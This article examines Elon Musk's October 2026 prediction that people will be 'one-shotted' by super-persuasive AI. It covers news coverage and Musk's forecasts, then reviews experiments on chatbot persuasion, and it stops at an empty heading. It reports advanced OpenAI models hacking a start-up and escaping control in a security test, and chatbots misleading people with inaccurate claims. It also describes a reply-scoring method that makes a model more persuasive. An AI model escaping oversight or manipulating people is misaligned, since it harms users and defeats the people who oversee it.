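# Elon Musk's October 2026 warning about super-persuasive superintelligence: what he said and what the evidence shows

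## What did Musk write, and what does it mean?

Late on 18 October 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, posted a prediction on X, the social network he controls. He wrote that many people would get "one-shotted" by "super persuasive super intelligences" and added, "I might be one of them." His prediction is about the power of artificial intelligence (AI) to change minds, which researchers and AI companies have been measuring in experiments for several years. Musk has a commercial stake in AI. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Musk renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026).

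Musk published the post at 11:35 pm Pacific time on 18 October 2026. It was 7:35 am on 19 October in London, so some accounts date the post to the 18th and others to the 19th. *Elon Musk says many people are going to get one-shotted* (Mark, 2026), an item on Investment Watch Blog, links to the post. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, which in this case gives 06:35 Universal Time.

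EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) pointed out within hours that Musk had not defined "one-shotted", given an example of anyone experiencing it, or explicitly identified the intelligences as AI. He also did not say how many people he meant by "many". Most of the work of testing his prediction is therefore deciding what he predicted.

### "One-shotted"

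The term "one-shot" comes from video games, where players usually win a fight by wearing down an opponent's health over many blows. An attack that takes all of it at once "one-shots" the victim, who has almost no chance to fight. Mark had to google the word before passing the post on, and at least one newsroom seems to have misunderstood it. Kommersant headlined its story *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026), which has Musk conceding that AI will surpass most people's intelligence.

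Internet users later began applying the word to people's minds. If someone leaves his marriage and career after a single ayahuasca retreat, for example, friends might say the drug one-shotted him. People also use the word for the effects of books, political theories and chatbots. The usage is often mocking, and it implies that one encounter did the damage and that the person cannot see it. Musk had already applied the verb to AI in 2025, in a remark about the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion.

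He almost certainly meant this sense in October, because the means he describes is persuasion. But the slang covers quite different events, since a chatbot might talk someone into a false belief, a bad investment, a romantic attachment or a delusion. Evidence that AI can bring about one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

Musk uses "one-shot" for something done to a person, which is unrelated to its technical uses, where a machine learns or succeeds at a task. In machine learning, one-shot learning means learning to recognise a category from a single example, such as identifying okapis after seeing one photograph of an okapi. A one-shot prompt contains one worked example of a task before the real question. Programmers also say that a model "one-shotted" an app if its first attempt ran without corrections.

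### "Super intelligences"

A month or two earlier, most people who follow AI would have read this phrase in only one way. In the research literature, "superintelligence", written as one word, means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, covers any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. A program that could beat every grandmaster at chess but do nothing else would not qualify.

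In September 2026 President Donald Trump gave the phrase a second meaning. He told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would from then on say "super" instead of "artificial". He complained that the word "artificial" "makes intelligence fake" (Schwartz, 2026, *'Artificial' or 'super'?*). When he polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). On 29 September he signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (White House, 2026).

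Under the order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. The order includes no test of ability. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis for a privacy professionals' association, explains that the order borrows the definition of AI already in federal law. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes that definition as a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives that people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that suggests films meets this definition, and so does the most powerful chatbot. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, raised the problem before the signing that Trump was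 rebranding AI with "an existing term of art".

The borrowed definition may be temporary. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to submit proposed legislative wording, including a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the statutes that now refer to AI. No such wording appears to have become public, and Giella, writing on 6 December, still gave the borrowed definition as the current one. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because his instructions, as Dickey summarises them, required him only to submit a proposal. The proposal would change the statute only if Congress passed it. Representative Ted Lieu of California forecast on 1 December that Congress would not use "SI" for AI, except for a model near or past "the high bar of super intelligence", a meaning similar to Bostrom's.

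The order binds the executive branch and nobody else. Heer (2026), in *Elon Musk, Toady*, likens it to a house style guide, which means that a businessman who adopts the new term does so by choice. Musk adopted it on 4 October. "No more AI", he wrote on X, then "SI" and "It's better". When a user asked about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, he replied "Yes, we will make that change", an exchange that Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) picked up the same day. (TechSpot found the old name still on the company's website and X account on 5 October.)

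But Musk also replied to his own post with "It always was" and a picture of the cover of Bostrom's book, as Pearl (2026) records in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*. Within half an hour, he had endorsed a label for all AI and illustrated it with a book about a kind of AI that would outclass humanity. Pearl remarked that Musk would eventually have to make clear whether he thought current models were superintelligent or was taking part in the president's branding exercise. Musk did not clarify this in his post of 18 October, two weeks later.

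The wording gives some clues to whether Musk meant superintelligence in Bostrom's sense or AI systems in general. AI companies usually write "superintelligence" as one word, while Musk wrote it as two, as the White House does. He had also sworn off the term "AI" two weeks earlier, so he was unlikely to write "super persuasive AIs". The adjective also suggests that he meant AI systems in general. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would presumably be better than anyone at changing minds, so calling it "super persuasive" would be nearly redundant. If "super intelligences" just means AI systems, the adjective distinguishes the unusually persuasive ones.

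However, the forum user srmanuel (2026), in *Welcome to the Singularity*, reproduces a reply that Musk sent five weeks later, on 22 November, to Liv Boeree, a science communicator and former poker professional: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." That sentence makes little sense if the term covers every film recommender, because those have existed for decades. Musk must have had some threshold in mind, at least by then, and believed that AI had crossed it. But his choice of words is weak evidence, because srmanuel reports that on the same day he also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" (the singularity being the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding) about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in his driving software.

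Musk seems most likely to have used "superintelligence", a name that had just come into fashion, for near-future AI systems stronger than those of October 2026. His meaning affects what counts as evidence. If he was writing about AI in general, experiments with existing chatbots test his prediction directly. If he meant superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, those experiments establish only a starting point, and his prediction would still need an argument that persuasive power keeps growing with intelligence.

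### Language models, persuasion and manipulation

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, which are trained on text and produce language. In the first and largest round of training, the model repeatedly guesses the next word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the numbers inside it. Developers then carry out further training, known as post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, such as how readily it argues or how often it agrees with its user. Grok and ChatGPT are chatbots built on such models. For persuasion, the important difference between a chatbot and a leaflet or television advertisement is that a chatbot can respond to what a person has just written, including answering an objection within seconds.

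Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. The term covers both a doctor who talks a patient into taking a medicine and a swindler. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. A chatbot that shows a worried parent accurate figures on vaccine safety is persuading without manipulating. It would be manipulating if it invented the figures, or if it threatened to end its friendship with a lonely user unless the user complied. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a model states only true facts but leaves out all those on the other side.

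Musk's sentence has words from both sides of this line. "Persuasive" is neutral, but "one-shotted" suggests a person who never put up any defence. If a model convinced millions of people of something true with one excellent argument, most onlookers would say those people had learned something, not that they had been one-shotted. A study can therefore find that AI is very persuasive without finding anything like what Musk described, so it matters whether the model in the study informed people or misled them.

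Researchers usually measure persuasion by experiment. They divide volunteers at random into a group that meets the persuasive message and a control group that does not, and then ask everyone how far they agree with some statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \text{average attitude (message group)} - \text{average attitude (control group)}$$

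If the message group averages 56 and the control group 50, the effect is 6 points. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the message is the best explanation for a gap too large to be due to chance.

An average can hide the kind of persuasion Musk was writing about. An average effect of 6 points could mean that everyone shifted by 6 points, which is a nudge, or that one person in ten shifted by 60 and the rest did not move at all, which is much more like a one-shot. Distinguishing between these cases requires looking at the spread of individual changes.

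### Four claims to test

As it stands, the post is too loose to be true or false. It does contain four claims that evidence could support or undermine:

1. One exposure is enough.
2. Many people will succumb.
3. Informed people are not safe.
4. The systems are far more persuasive than humans.

The slang term "one-shotted" implies that a single exposure is enough. The natural test is to record people's views before and after one conversation, and again some weeks later, because a change of mind that fades within a week would hardly count. Someone who slides into a delusion over three hundred hours of chat has been harmed, perhaps seriously, but has not been one-shotted in the strict sense. Such cases would support a warning about chatbots, though not quite the one Musk gave.

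Musk's "many" could mean a large number of people or a large fraction of humanity. If a chatbot with a hundred million users overwhelmed one in a thousand of them, that would be a hundred thousand people. Musk could fairly call that many, even though 99.9% of users would be unharmed. His prediction is far bolder if "many" means a large fraction of humanity. The evidence has to cover severity as well as numbers, because a million people who each move two points on a survey scale have not succumbed.

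The claim that even informed people are at risk rests on "I might be one of them". Musk runs an AI business and has just predicted the attack, so if he is at risk, knowing about the danger is no guarantee against it. But he may have been joking or being modest, and "might" commits him to very little. Experimenters can test the claim by telling some participants that they are talking to an AI that is trying to change their minds, and by comparing people who know a lot about the subject, or about AI, with people who know little. If warnings or expertise removed most of the AI's persuasive effect, that would be evidence against the claim. If they made no difference, the results would support the claim and make it the most worrying part of the post, even though it reads like an offhand remark.

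"Super persuasive" needs a baseline, and the demanding one is superhuman persuasion, which means changing minds more effectively than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions. Beating volunteers who type for a small fee is less impressive than beating professional campaigners, and if the AI writes five times as much text in the same number of minutes, the contest may be measuring typing speed rather than persuasive skill. A model no better than an ordinary doorstep canvasser could still win over more people than any canvasser in history by holding millions of conversations at once. That would support the claim that many people will succumb, but not the claim that AI is more skilled at persuasion than humans.

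Some of these claims could also be true without the others. An AI might argue better than every living human and still overwhelm almost nobody, if no argument can do much to change an adult's settled views. A mediocre AI might also ruin the lives of a few vulnerable people in an evening. Musk's prediction in its strongest form requires all four claims to be true.

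## How was the post reported, and what else has Musk said about AI?

Musk explained so little that any newsroom that wanted to write more than a few lines had to supply the rest itself. Some added background from elsewhere. Others changed the prediction, and one changed it so much that its report mentioned persuasion only when quoting him.

### Russia and Azerbaijan

Russian outlets were among the first to report the post. Profile, a business magazine, published a story about ninety minutes after it appeared. The story's opening line, a fair paraphrase, says many people may be unable to withstand a super-persuasive superintelligence. The business daily Kommersant followed within two hours, with a headline about AI surpassing most people's intelligence. Its article added that Musk did not rule out being among the people whom a neural network (the type of program behind modern AI) will replace.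 But the one sentence it quotes from the post describes a "super-persuasive superintelligence" overcoming many people at a stroke, perhaps including Musk, and is not about AI surpassing people's intelligence or replacing them.

The translation is better than the rest of the story. The Russian phrase, *враз повержены*, means roughly "felled in one go", which keeps the sense of a single blow in "one-shotted" but loses the video-game reference and the mocking tone. The translation also makes Musk's plural "super intelligences" singular, so a Russian reader is more likely to picture one enormous mind than many chatbots. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, and the news sites Life.ru and Zerkalo, the latter in Azerbaijan, printed the same sentence with at most a word or two changed. They probably all took it from one source, such as a news agency, so their agreement is not evidence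 that the translation is right.

The opening lines of these stories may also explain Kommersant's mistake. Zerkalo and Rossiyskaya Gazeta both began, in nearly the same words, by saying Musk believes AI will defeat many people, and neither mentioned persuasion in that first line. Someone who read only that line could take "defeat" to mean "outperform", and then assume Musk meant that people would lose their jobs. Nothing in the post supports either step. Software can replace a worker without persuading him of anything, and a chatbot could talk him into a bad investment even if it couldn't do his job.

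Rossiyskaya Gazeta kept persuasion in its headline, but more than half of its story is about an article in the medical journal *The Lancet* on 17 threats to humanity. According to the newspaper's summary, people might use AI to develop biological weapons, or build it into critical social infrastructure, with results that include mass political deepfakes, blackmail and autonomous nuclear weapons. Humanity might also lose control of a general AI. Only the deepfakes have much to do with persuasion. The newspaper does not attribute any of these warnings to Musk, but a hurried reader could think he had warned about bioweapons.

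Life.ru's additions stay closer to the subject. It briefly defined superintelligence and wrote that Musk was drawing attention to its power to persuade even people who think they are resistant. That is a sensible reading of "I might be one of them", but Musk wrote nothing about who considers themselves resistant. Zerkalo used the rest of its article to cover the renaming of AI.

### Britain and China

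IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) accurately noted in its headline that Musk "Offers No Evidence Yet". But the short summary that the site supplies to search engines and social networks described Musk as "acknowledging no such capability has been demonstrated", which he had not done. He may still have believed that he had plenty of evidence, and five weeks later he declared that superintelligence had arrived. The summary also specifies "future superintelligent AI", which adopts Bostrom's position on a question that Musk had left open. EconoTimes avoided both mistakes by printing his words and then listing what he had left out.

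The most elaborate version came from China, where the portal 中华网 (China.com) ran an article in its military section on 22 October, credited to the AI news outlet 新智元. *马斯克：人类将被AI“一击拿下” 认知劫持的威胁* explains the gaming slang correctly. It then credits Musk with identifying "cognitive hijacking", its term for a danger deadlier than the physical destruction of the *Terminator* films.

In the article's account of the hijacking, a superintelligence would draw on all of humanity's history, psychology and sociology. Within a second it would work out a person's character weaknesses, emotional state and values, then implant opinions using perfect logic and a tone matched to the person's mood. One deep conversation would be enough to make people willingly change their position, or even make decisions that go against their original intentions.

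None of this is in the post. The hypothesis is not foolish, and it is more specific than anything Musk wrote, because experimenters can test whether a model persuades people better when it knows more about them. But the article gives no evidence for any step. It presents the mechanism as the meaning of "one-shotted", so readers might well believe that the head of an AI company described how his technology would take over their minds.

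### Other remarks from the same weeks

Spanish-language and Turkish newsrooms seem to have largely passed over the post and covered other things Musk said in October. In Mexico, *Una IA un millón de veces más inteligente* (Mendoza, 2026) reported on Musk's interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson. The headline describes a single AI a million times more intelligent, but in the quotation Musk imagines a world with a million times more digital than biological intelligence, in which he finds it hard to see humans staying in control. He adds that he hopes AI will be nice to us.

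Those are different scenarios. A million times more digital intelligence in total could mean a vast number of systems, each about as clever as a person, which could persuade people through sheer numbers. A single mind a million times cleverer than ours might have an argument that no one can resist, though nobody knows.

In *Elon Musk uyarıyor*, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported that Musk backed a new policy at the AI company Anthropic that forbids mistreating its models, on the grounds that a tormented superintelligence could later put humanity at risk by seeking revenge. An Argentine story of 14 October, iProfesional's *Elon Musk lanzó una advertencia sobre el futuro de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), appears to concern the same remark. However, its summary attributes the risk to "violent methods" used while developing intelligent systems, which sounds more like mistreatment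 by developers than by users.

Neither the control remark nor the revenge remark is about persuasion. An AI that sought revenge or escaped human control could do serious harm without persuading anyone.

### Musk's warnings since 2014

Musk's main worry for most of the time he has talked about AI has been control. His best-known statement of it is from 2014, when he said that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". TechRadar ran the line as a quotation of the day twelve years later, in an article noting that many people who work on AI liken it to a higher power (Afifi-Sabet (2026), *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*). In August 2014 Musk also tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, and that this was unfortunately looking more and more probable (given in Spanish in Alvy (2015), *Superinteligencias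 futuras*). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.

By 2026 Musk was often joking about the dangers of AI. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles in September, someone asked him about fears that AI would end humanity. He replied that he did not want to disappoint anyone, but that we would all die some day anyway (Topçu, 2026, *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması*). TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026) also treated the answer as a joke. It is a poor answer, because people who worry about extinction are not worried that individuals are mortal.

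Musk's remarks about himself shed the most light on the October post. On 10 October, just over a week before he published it, he told an audience of Tesla owners and technology enthusiasts that he had "a little bit of cyber psychosis", then added, "Maybe a lot actually." He said he had had "AI or SI psychosis probably like half a dozen times" that year. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Says He's Been Struggling With AI Psychosis*, points out that some experts use "AI psychosis" for cases where a chatbot feeds a user's delusions, sometimes with terrible results. People also use the term to taunt technology bosses who are too excited about AI, and some of those bosses have adopted it with pride.

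Musk discussed the subject again in December, in an interview of about an hour and a half with the American podcaster Tim Pool. According to RT en Español's *Elon Musk confiesa que sufrió "ciberpsicosis de superinteligencia"* (2026), he again put the number of episodes at about six for the year. The repeated figure could mean that he had no more episodes after October, or that he never counted them. He compared the feeling to a punch in the face, which stuns you even if you know it is coming. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji adds that he was shaken by seeing things happen that he believed he had predicted.

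The punch in the December interview is similar to being "one-shotted", because a single blow fells someone who had every warning. This similarity makes it more likely that "I might be one of them" was partly sincere. In the interview, however, the blow comes from the pace of events. Musk did not describe a chatbot changing his mind, and being amazed by a machine is different from being persuaded by one. If he had the same feeling in mind when he wrote the post, "super persuasive" was an odd way to describe it, and the prediction may be based more on his own astonishment than on anything he had seen an AI do to other people.

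### How have his forecasts fared?

In the same December interview, Musk said his predictions about superintelligence had been off by only about a year, and some by less. Readers can partly check this claim against his public forecasts.

Musk made the clearest of his AI forecasts whose deadline has passed in April 2024. He told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI "smarter than any one human" would probably arrive "around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Morris (2024) quotes the forecast in full in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. The forecast depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up, a condition that Slashdot's *Musk Predicts AI Will Overtake Human Intelligence Next Year* includes.

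As the deadline approached, Musk spoke as if the forecast would come true. When he launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", according to Fortune (2025). But on any ordinary reading, the forecast failed. At the end of 2025, the best models could outscore most specialists on written exams, but nobody could safely leave one to work alone on a project lasting several weeks, as many people can.

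In a reply to Liv Boeree on 22 November 2026, which srmanuel reproduces, Musk declared that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived. If he was right, it came almost eleven months later than he had forecast. That is a large error for a forecast that looked less than two years ahead, but a small one compared with the errors of people who expected nothing of the sort for decades. Musk was also judging his own forecast. By late 2026 AI systems were outperforming leading experts in parts of mathematics and programming while still making mistakes that a careful person would not. Whether that makes them "smarter than any one human" depends on the test used, and Musk never named one.

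PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* quotes a sceptic named Villanustre, who thought machines were no closer to real intelligence than they had been fifty years earlier and were highly unlikely to achieve it within a decade. Villanustre was right that Musk's first deadline was too early, but the claim of no progress in fifty years looks much worse today than Musk's dates do. Villanustre also defined intelligence as requiring consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to detect in a machine, so no achievement by an AI could have proved the sceptic wrong.

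In 2022 Musk said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans in all areas, had not arrived by 2029. Some experts offered to bet $500,000 against him in Fortune's *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* (2022). They now look much less likely to win that bet than when they offered it.

His longer-range forecasts have tended to stay about five years away. In the 2024 interval he also expected AI to exceed the abilities of all humans within five years, or by 2029. He wrote to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on X that AI "probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence in 4 or 5 years", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*. In July 2026 he gave *The Economist* another forecast of about five years, or by 2031.

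News outlets disagree about what Musk forecast in July. Kommersant reported him as saying that AI would handle any task better than a person within five years. Life.ru reported that it would surpass the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years, and that people might lose control ten years after that. iProfesional's *Elon Musk predijo cuándo los humanos perderán el control total* (2026) uses the vaguer phrase "human capacity". These thresholds are very different, because an AI that beat every person at every task might still be no match for eight billion people dividing up the work. If Life.ru is right, Musk's date for much the same event slipped by about two years between 2024 and 2026, but if Kommersant is right, he may have been forecasting something else and may not have moved the date at all.

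Either version is also hard to reconcile with what he said in November. In July he expected AI to need about five more years, but four months later he said unequivocal superintelligence was already here. He may have revised his view after seeing newer models, or he may use "superintelligence" for something well short of beating people at everything. If so, the word in his October post should not be given too much weight either.

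Overall, Musk has been right that AI would improve very fast, but his one forecast whose date can be checked was too early. This record makes his views on AI progress worth considering. It is much weaker support for his prediction about persuasion, because all of these forecasts concern how capable AI will be. Someone could correctly predict when AI will become smarter than any professor and still be wrong about whether it could change a stubborn person's political views.

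### Why does he build it?

Musk has been warning about AI since at least 2014, and he has been selling it since he founded xAI in 2023. In August 2026, he gave one explanation for doing both to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He said AI would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control one day, so SpaceX's AI division had to build it before other companies did.

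Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, replied that the conclusion does not follow, because if AI will escape control whoever builds it, it should not matter who builds it first. Landymore compares Musk to someone who is certain that nuclear war will destroy everyone and so wants to build the biggest bomb first. Rivals such as Anthropic at least argue that they can be trusted to build AI safely, but according to Landymore, Musk did not claim even that. Landymore writes for Futurism, which is usually critical of Musk, but the objection is a good one, though limited.

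Musk said in the Isaacson interview that AI should be built to seek the truth and to be curious, which is something like the premise the argument needs. A company might be unable to control a superintelligence but still have shaped its character beforehand, just as parents have some influence over what sort of adults their children become but can't control them once they grow up. On this view, it matters a great deal who builds the superintelligence, and hoping that AI will be nice to us is less passive than it sounds.

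But the repaired argument requires three things. The character that developers give an AI has to last as the system becomes far more capable, and nobody has shown that it would. Musk's company also has to be better than its competitors at instilling a good character. Landymore thinks Grok's record counts heavily against that, citing the time it called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler. Finally, being first has to determine the outcome. If four companies build uncontrollable systems within a year of one another, humanity has to live with all four, including the one from the most careless company. Racing to be first also leaves everybody less time for the careful upbringing the argument depends on.

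His second, simpler reason is that he expects the results to be mostly good. At the Grok 4 launch, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity. Life.ru reports that he expects AI and robots to bring an age of abundance, with goods and services easier to get, after what may be a difficult transition. He told Tim Pool he thinks that if people could see what life will be like in ten or fifteen years, most would press a button to go straight there.

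He may be right, but the button skips the ten or fifteen years that people object to. Pool had just asked him about people who spend years perfecting a skill and then watch AI take over the work, and they have to live through that period. The same objection applies to the October prediction, because the prospect of a pleasant life in 2040 is little comfort to someone overwhelmed by a persuasive machine in 2028.

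When asked about the dangers, Musk has sometimes been fatalistic. In July, his advice was to "enjoy the ride". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) pointed out that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test. He could not have responded to news he had not heard, but this is still strange advice from one of the few people who can influence how AI is developed. Musk could slow his own company's work or publish tests of how well Grok changes minds, without having to persuade any competitor.

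## How far can one conversation with an AI change what people believe?

Outside researchers have tested how well versions of Grok and its main rivals change minds by having them talk with tens of thousands of volunteers. In a typical experiment, one chat of about ten minutes moves people by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a big effect for political persuasion, where campaign advertisements achieve very little. The average person is still far from being one-shotted, although some people move much further than the average.

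### How the experiments work

In nearly all the experiments, researchers randomly assign participants either to a control group or to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. They usually recruit participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone rates the same statement before and after, and often explains the first rating in a few sentences.

People's earlier views are the best predictor of their later ones, so accounting for the first rating lets researchers detect much smaller effects. They can also use it to check whether a chatbot won over people who disagreed with it or only strengthened the views of those who already agreed.

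The control group also rates the statement twice, because answering a question can be enough to make someone reconsider their answer. Some teams also give the control group its own chat. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on six models including Grok 4, the control group talks to the chatbot about travel while the other participants discuss policy, so both groups spend time chatting with an AI.

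The better studies also contact people again weeks later. Right after the conversation, a volunteer might change an answer to please the researchers or to be polite to the chatbot. Those motives are probably weaker a month later, so any change that remains is more likely to be a real change of mind.

### The largest study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, describes the largest set of these experiments, which ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Across three experiments, 42,357 people talked to 19 language models about 707 political positions, on subjects such as housing costs, immigration and public-sector strikes. The paper's total of 76,977 participants is higher because some people joined more than one experiment and were counted each time.

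Volunteers earned the same fee whether they stopped after two turns or continued to the limit of ten. The average conversation still lasted seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that people found it interesting to argue with a chatbot.

Across all conditions, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on average towards the chatbot's side. People who had disagreed with that side at the start moved further, by 15.2 points. The most persuasive model without any extra training was the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 11.8 points. Grok-3-beta, xAI's newest model in the sample, moved people 9.1 points, even though it was probably the largest of the 19 models.

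Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most effective settings. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose settings looked most persuasive. Those conversations moved people by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. A 26.1-point shift would take someone from firm opposition, at 25, to just past the midpoint.

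When the team contacted people a month after they talked to GPT-4o, only 36% to 42% of the original shift remained. In one group, the shift had shrunk from 8.8 points to 3.2.

The difference between talking to a chatbot and reading what it wrote had also mostly disappeared after a month. Some volunteers had only read a 200-word text by GPT-4o, which moved them 6.1 points on the day, much less than the conversation did. A month later, 3.0 points of that shift remained, almost exactly as much as remained from the conversation. These follow-up estimates are too imprecise to prove that a conversation is no better than a short text in the long run, but they are a good reason for caution about results from surveys taken minutes after the conversation, as most results in this field are.

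Written arguments sometimes have even less effect. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts to read on ten political issues. People who read GPT-4's arguments changed their views no more than those who read neutral text.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the chatbots in many ways to find out what makes them more persuasive. The table gives the average gain from each change, in points.

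| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the first round of training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
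| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The first row compares two versions of GPT-4o that probably differ only in their post-training, and the gain is more than twice what the team would expect from a model with ten times the computing power behind it. Among commercial models, in fact, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness at all. (Whether these trends would hold for an AI far beyond today's is a separate question.)

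The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's view. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small open-source model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations gained almost nothing. Anyone with modest equipment could use the same reply-scoring method, and no company's safety rules would stop them.

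Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. The team gave models each volunteer's opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender, education and party. The Chinese article about "cognitive hijacking" imagined a superintelligence that wins people over by reading their character and mood. These results are evidence against that idea as a description of present models, but they do not refute it, because a short questionnaire reveals much less about a person than a year of private conversations with a chatbot would.

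The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective instruction was to present as many facts and as much evidence as it could, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners favour did worse than the plain request: framing the argument around the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing.

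Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, which hardly anyone could check in nine minutes. Fact-checking software, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims in the study as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive settings, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

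The evidence weakly suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the team told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, however, false claims were also no more persuasive than the same number of true ones. A chatbot that is trying to produce 25 claims may include false ones because it runs out of good ones.

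A more recent study casts doubt on whether instructions about facts make newer models more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 volunteers in August and November 2025, using the same instructions. Overall, the instructions made no difference. They helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 but roughly halved GPT-5's effect. Conversations full of sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those in which the model urged people to do something, such as contact a politician, were associated with the largest shifts in opinion. The study covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants, and the models themselves decided when to urge action, perhaps when people were already changing their minds. Even with these limits, the results are a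 reason to doubt that AI persuasion in general depends on presenting many facts.

Grok 4, made by Musk's company xAI, was the least persuasive model in that comparison. In November it increased the share of people on its side by about 12 percentage points, compared with 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Voters in three countries

Many people have barely thought about the policies in these studies, so their opinions are easier to change than their views of presidential candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views of candidates during the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, more than 5,800 people discussed candidates with a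 chatbot, and 500 more discussed a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model's instructions were to be respectful, rely on facts and fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

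Lin and colleagues report that the chatbots changed people's preferences between candidates by more than video advertisements typically do. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbots strengthened the views of people who already agreed but seemed to have more effect on opponents, and factual arguments worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, close to what Hackenburg's team found in Britain.

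The chatbots got some facts wrong despite instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai warn that AI can exploit gaps in models' knowledge, "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A chatbot can therefore mislead voters even if nobody set it up to do so.

The second is that the volunteers knew the AI would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia (2025) gives as a reason to doubt that the results would carry over to real campaigns. It is also some evidence for the claim that informed people are not safe, because the chatbots still shifted the views of people who had exactly the kind of warning that Musk has. But there was no comparison group without a warning, so nobody can say how much the warning helped.

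### Conspiracy theories

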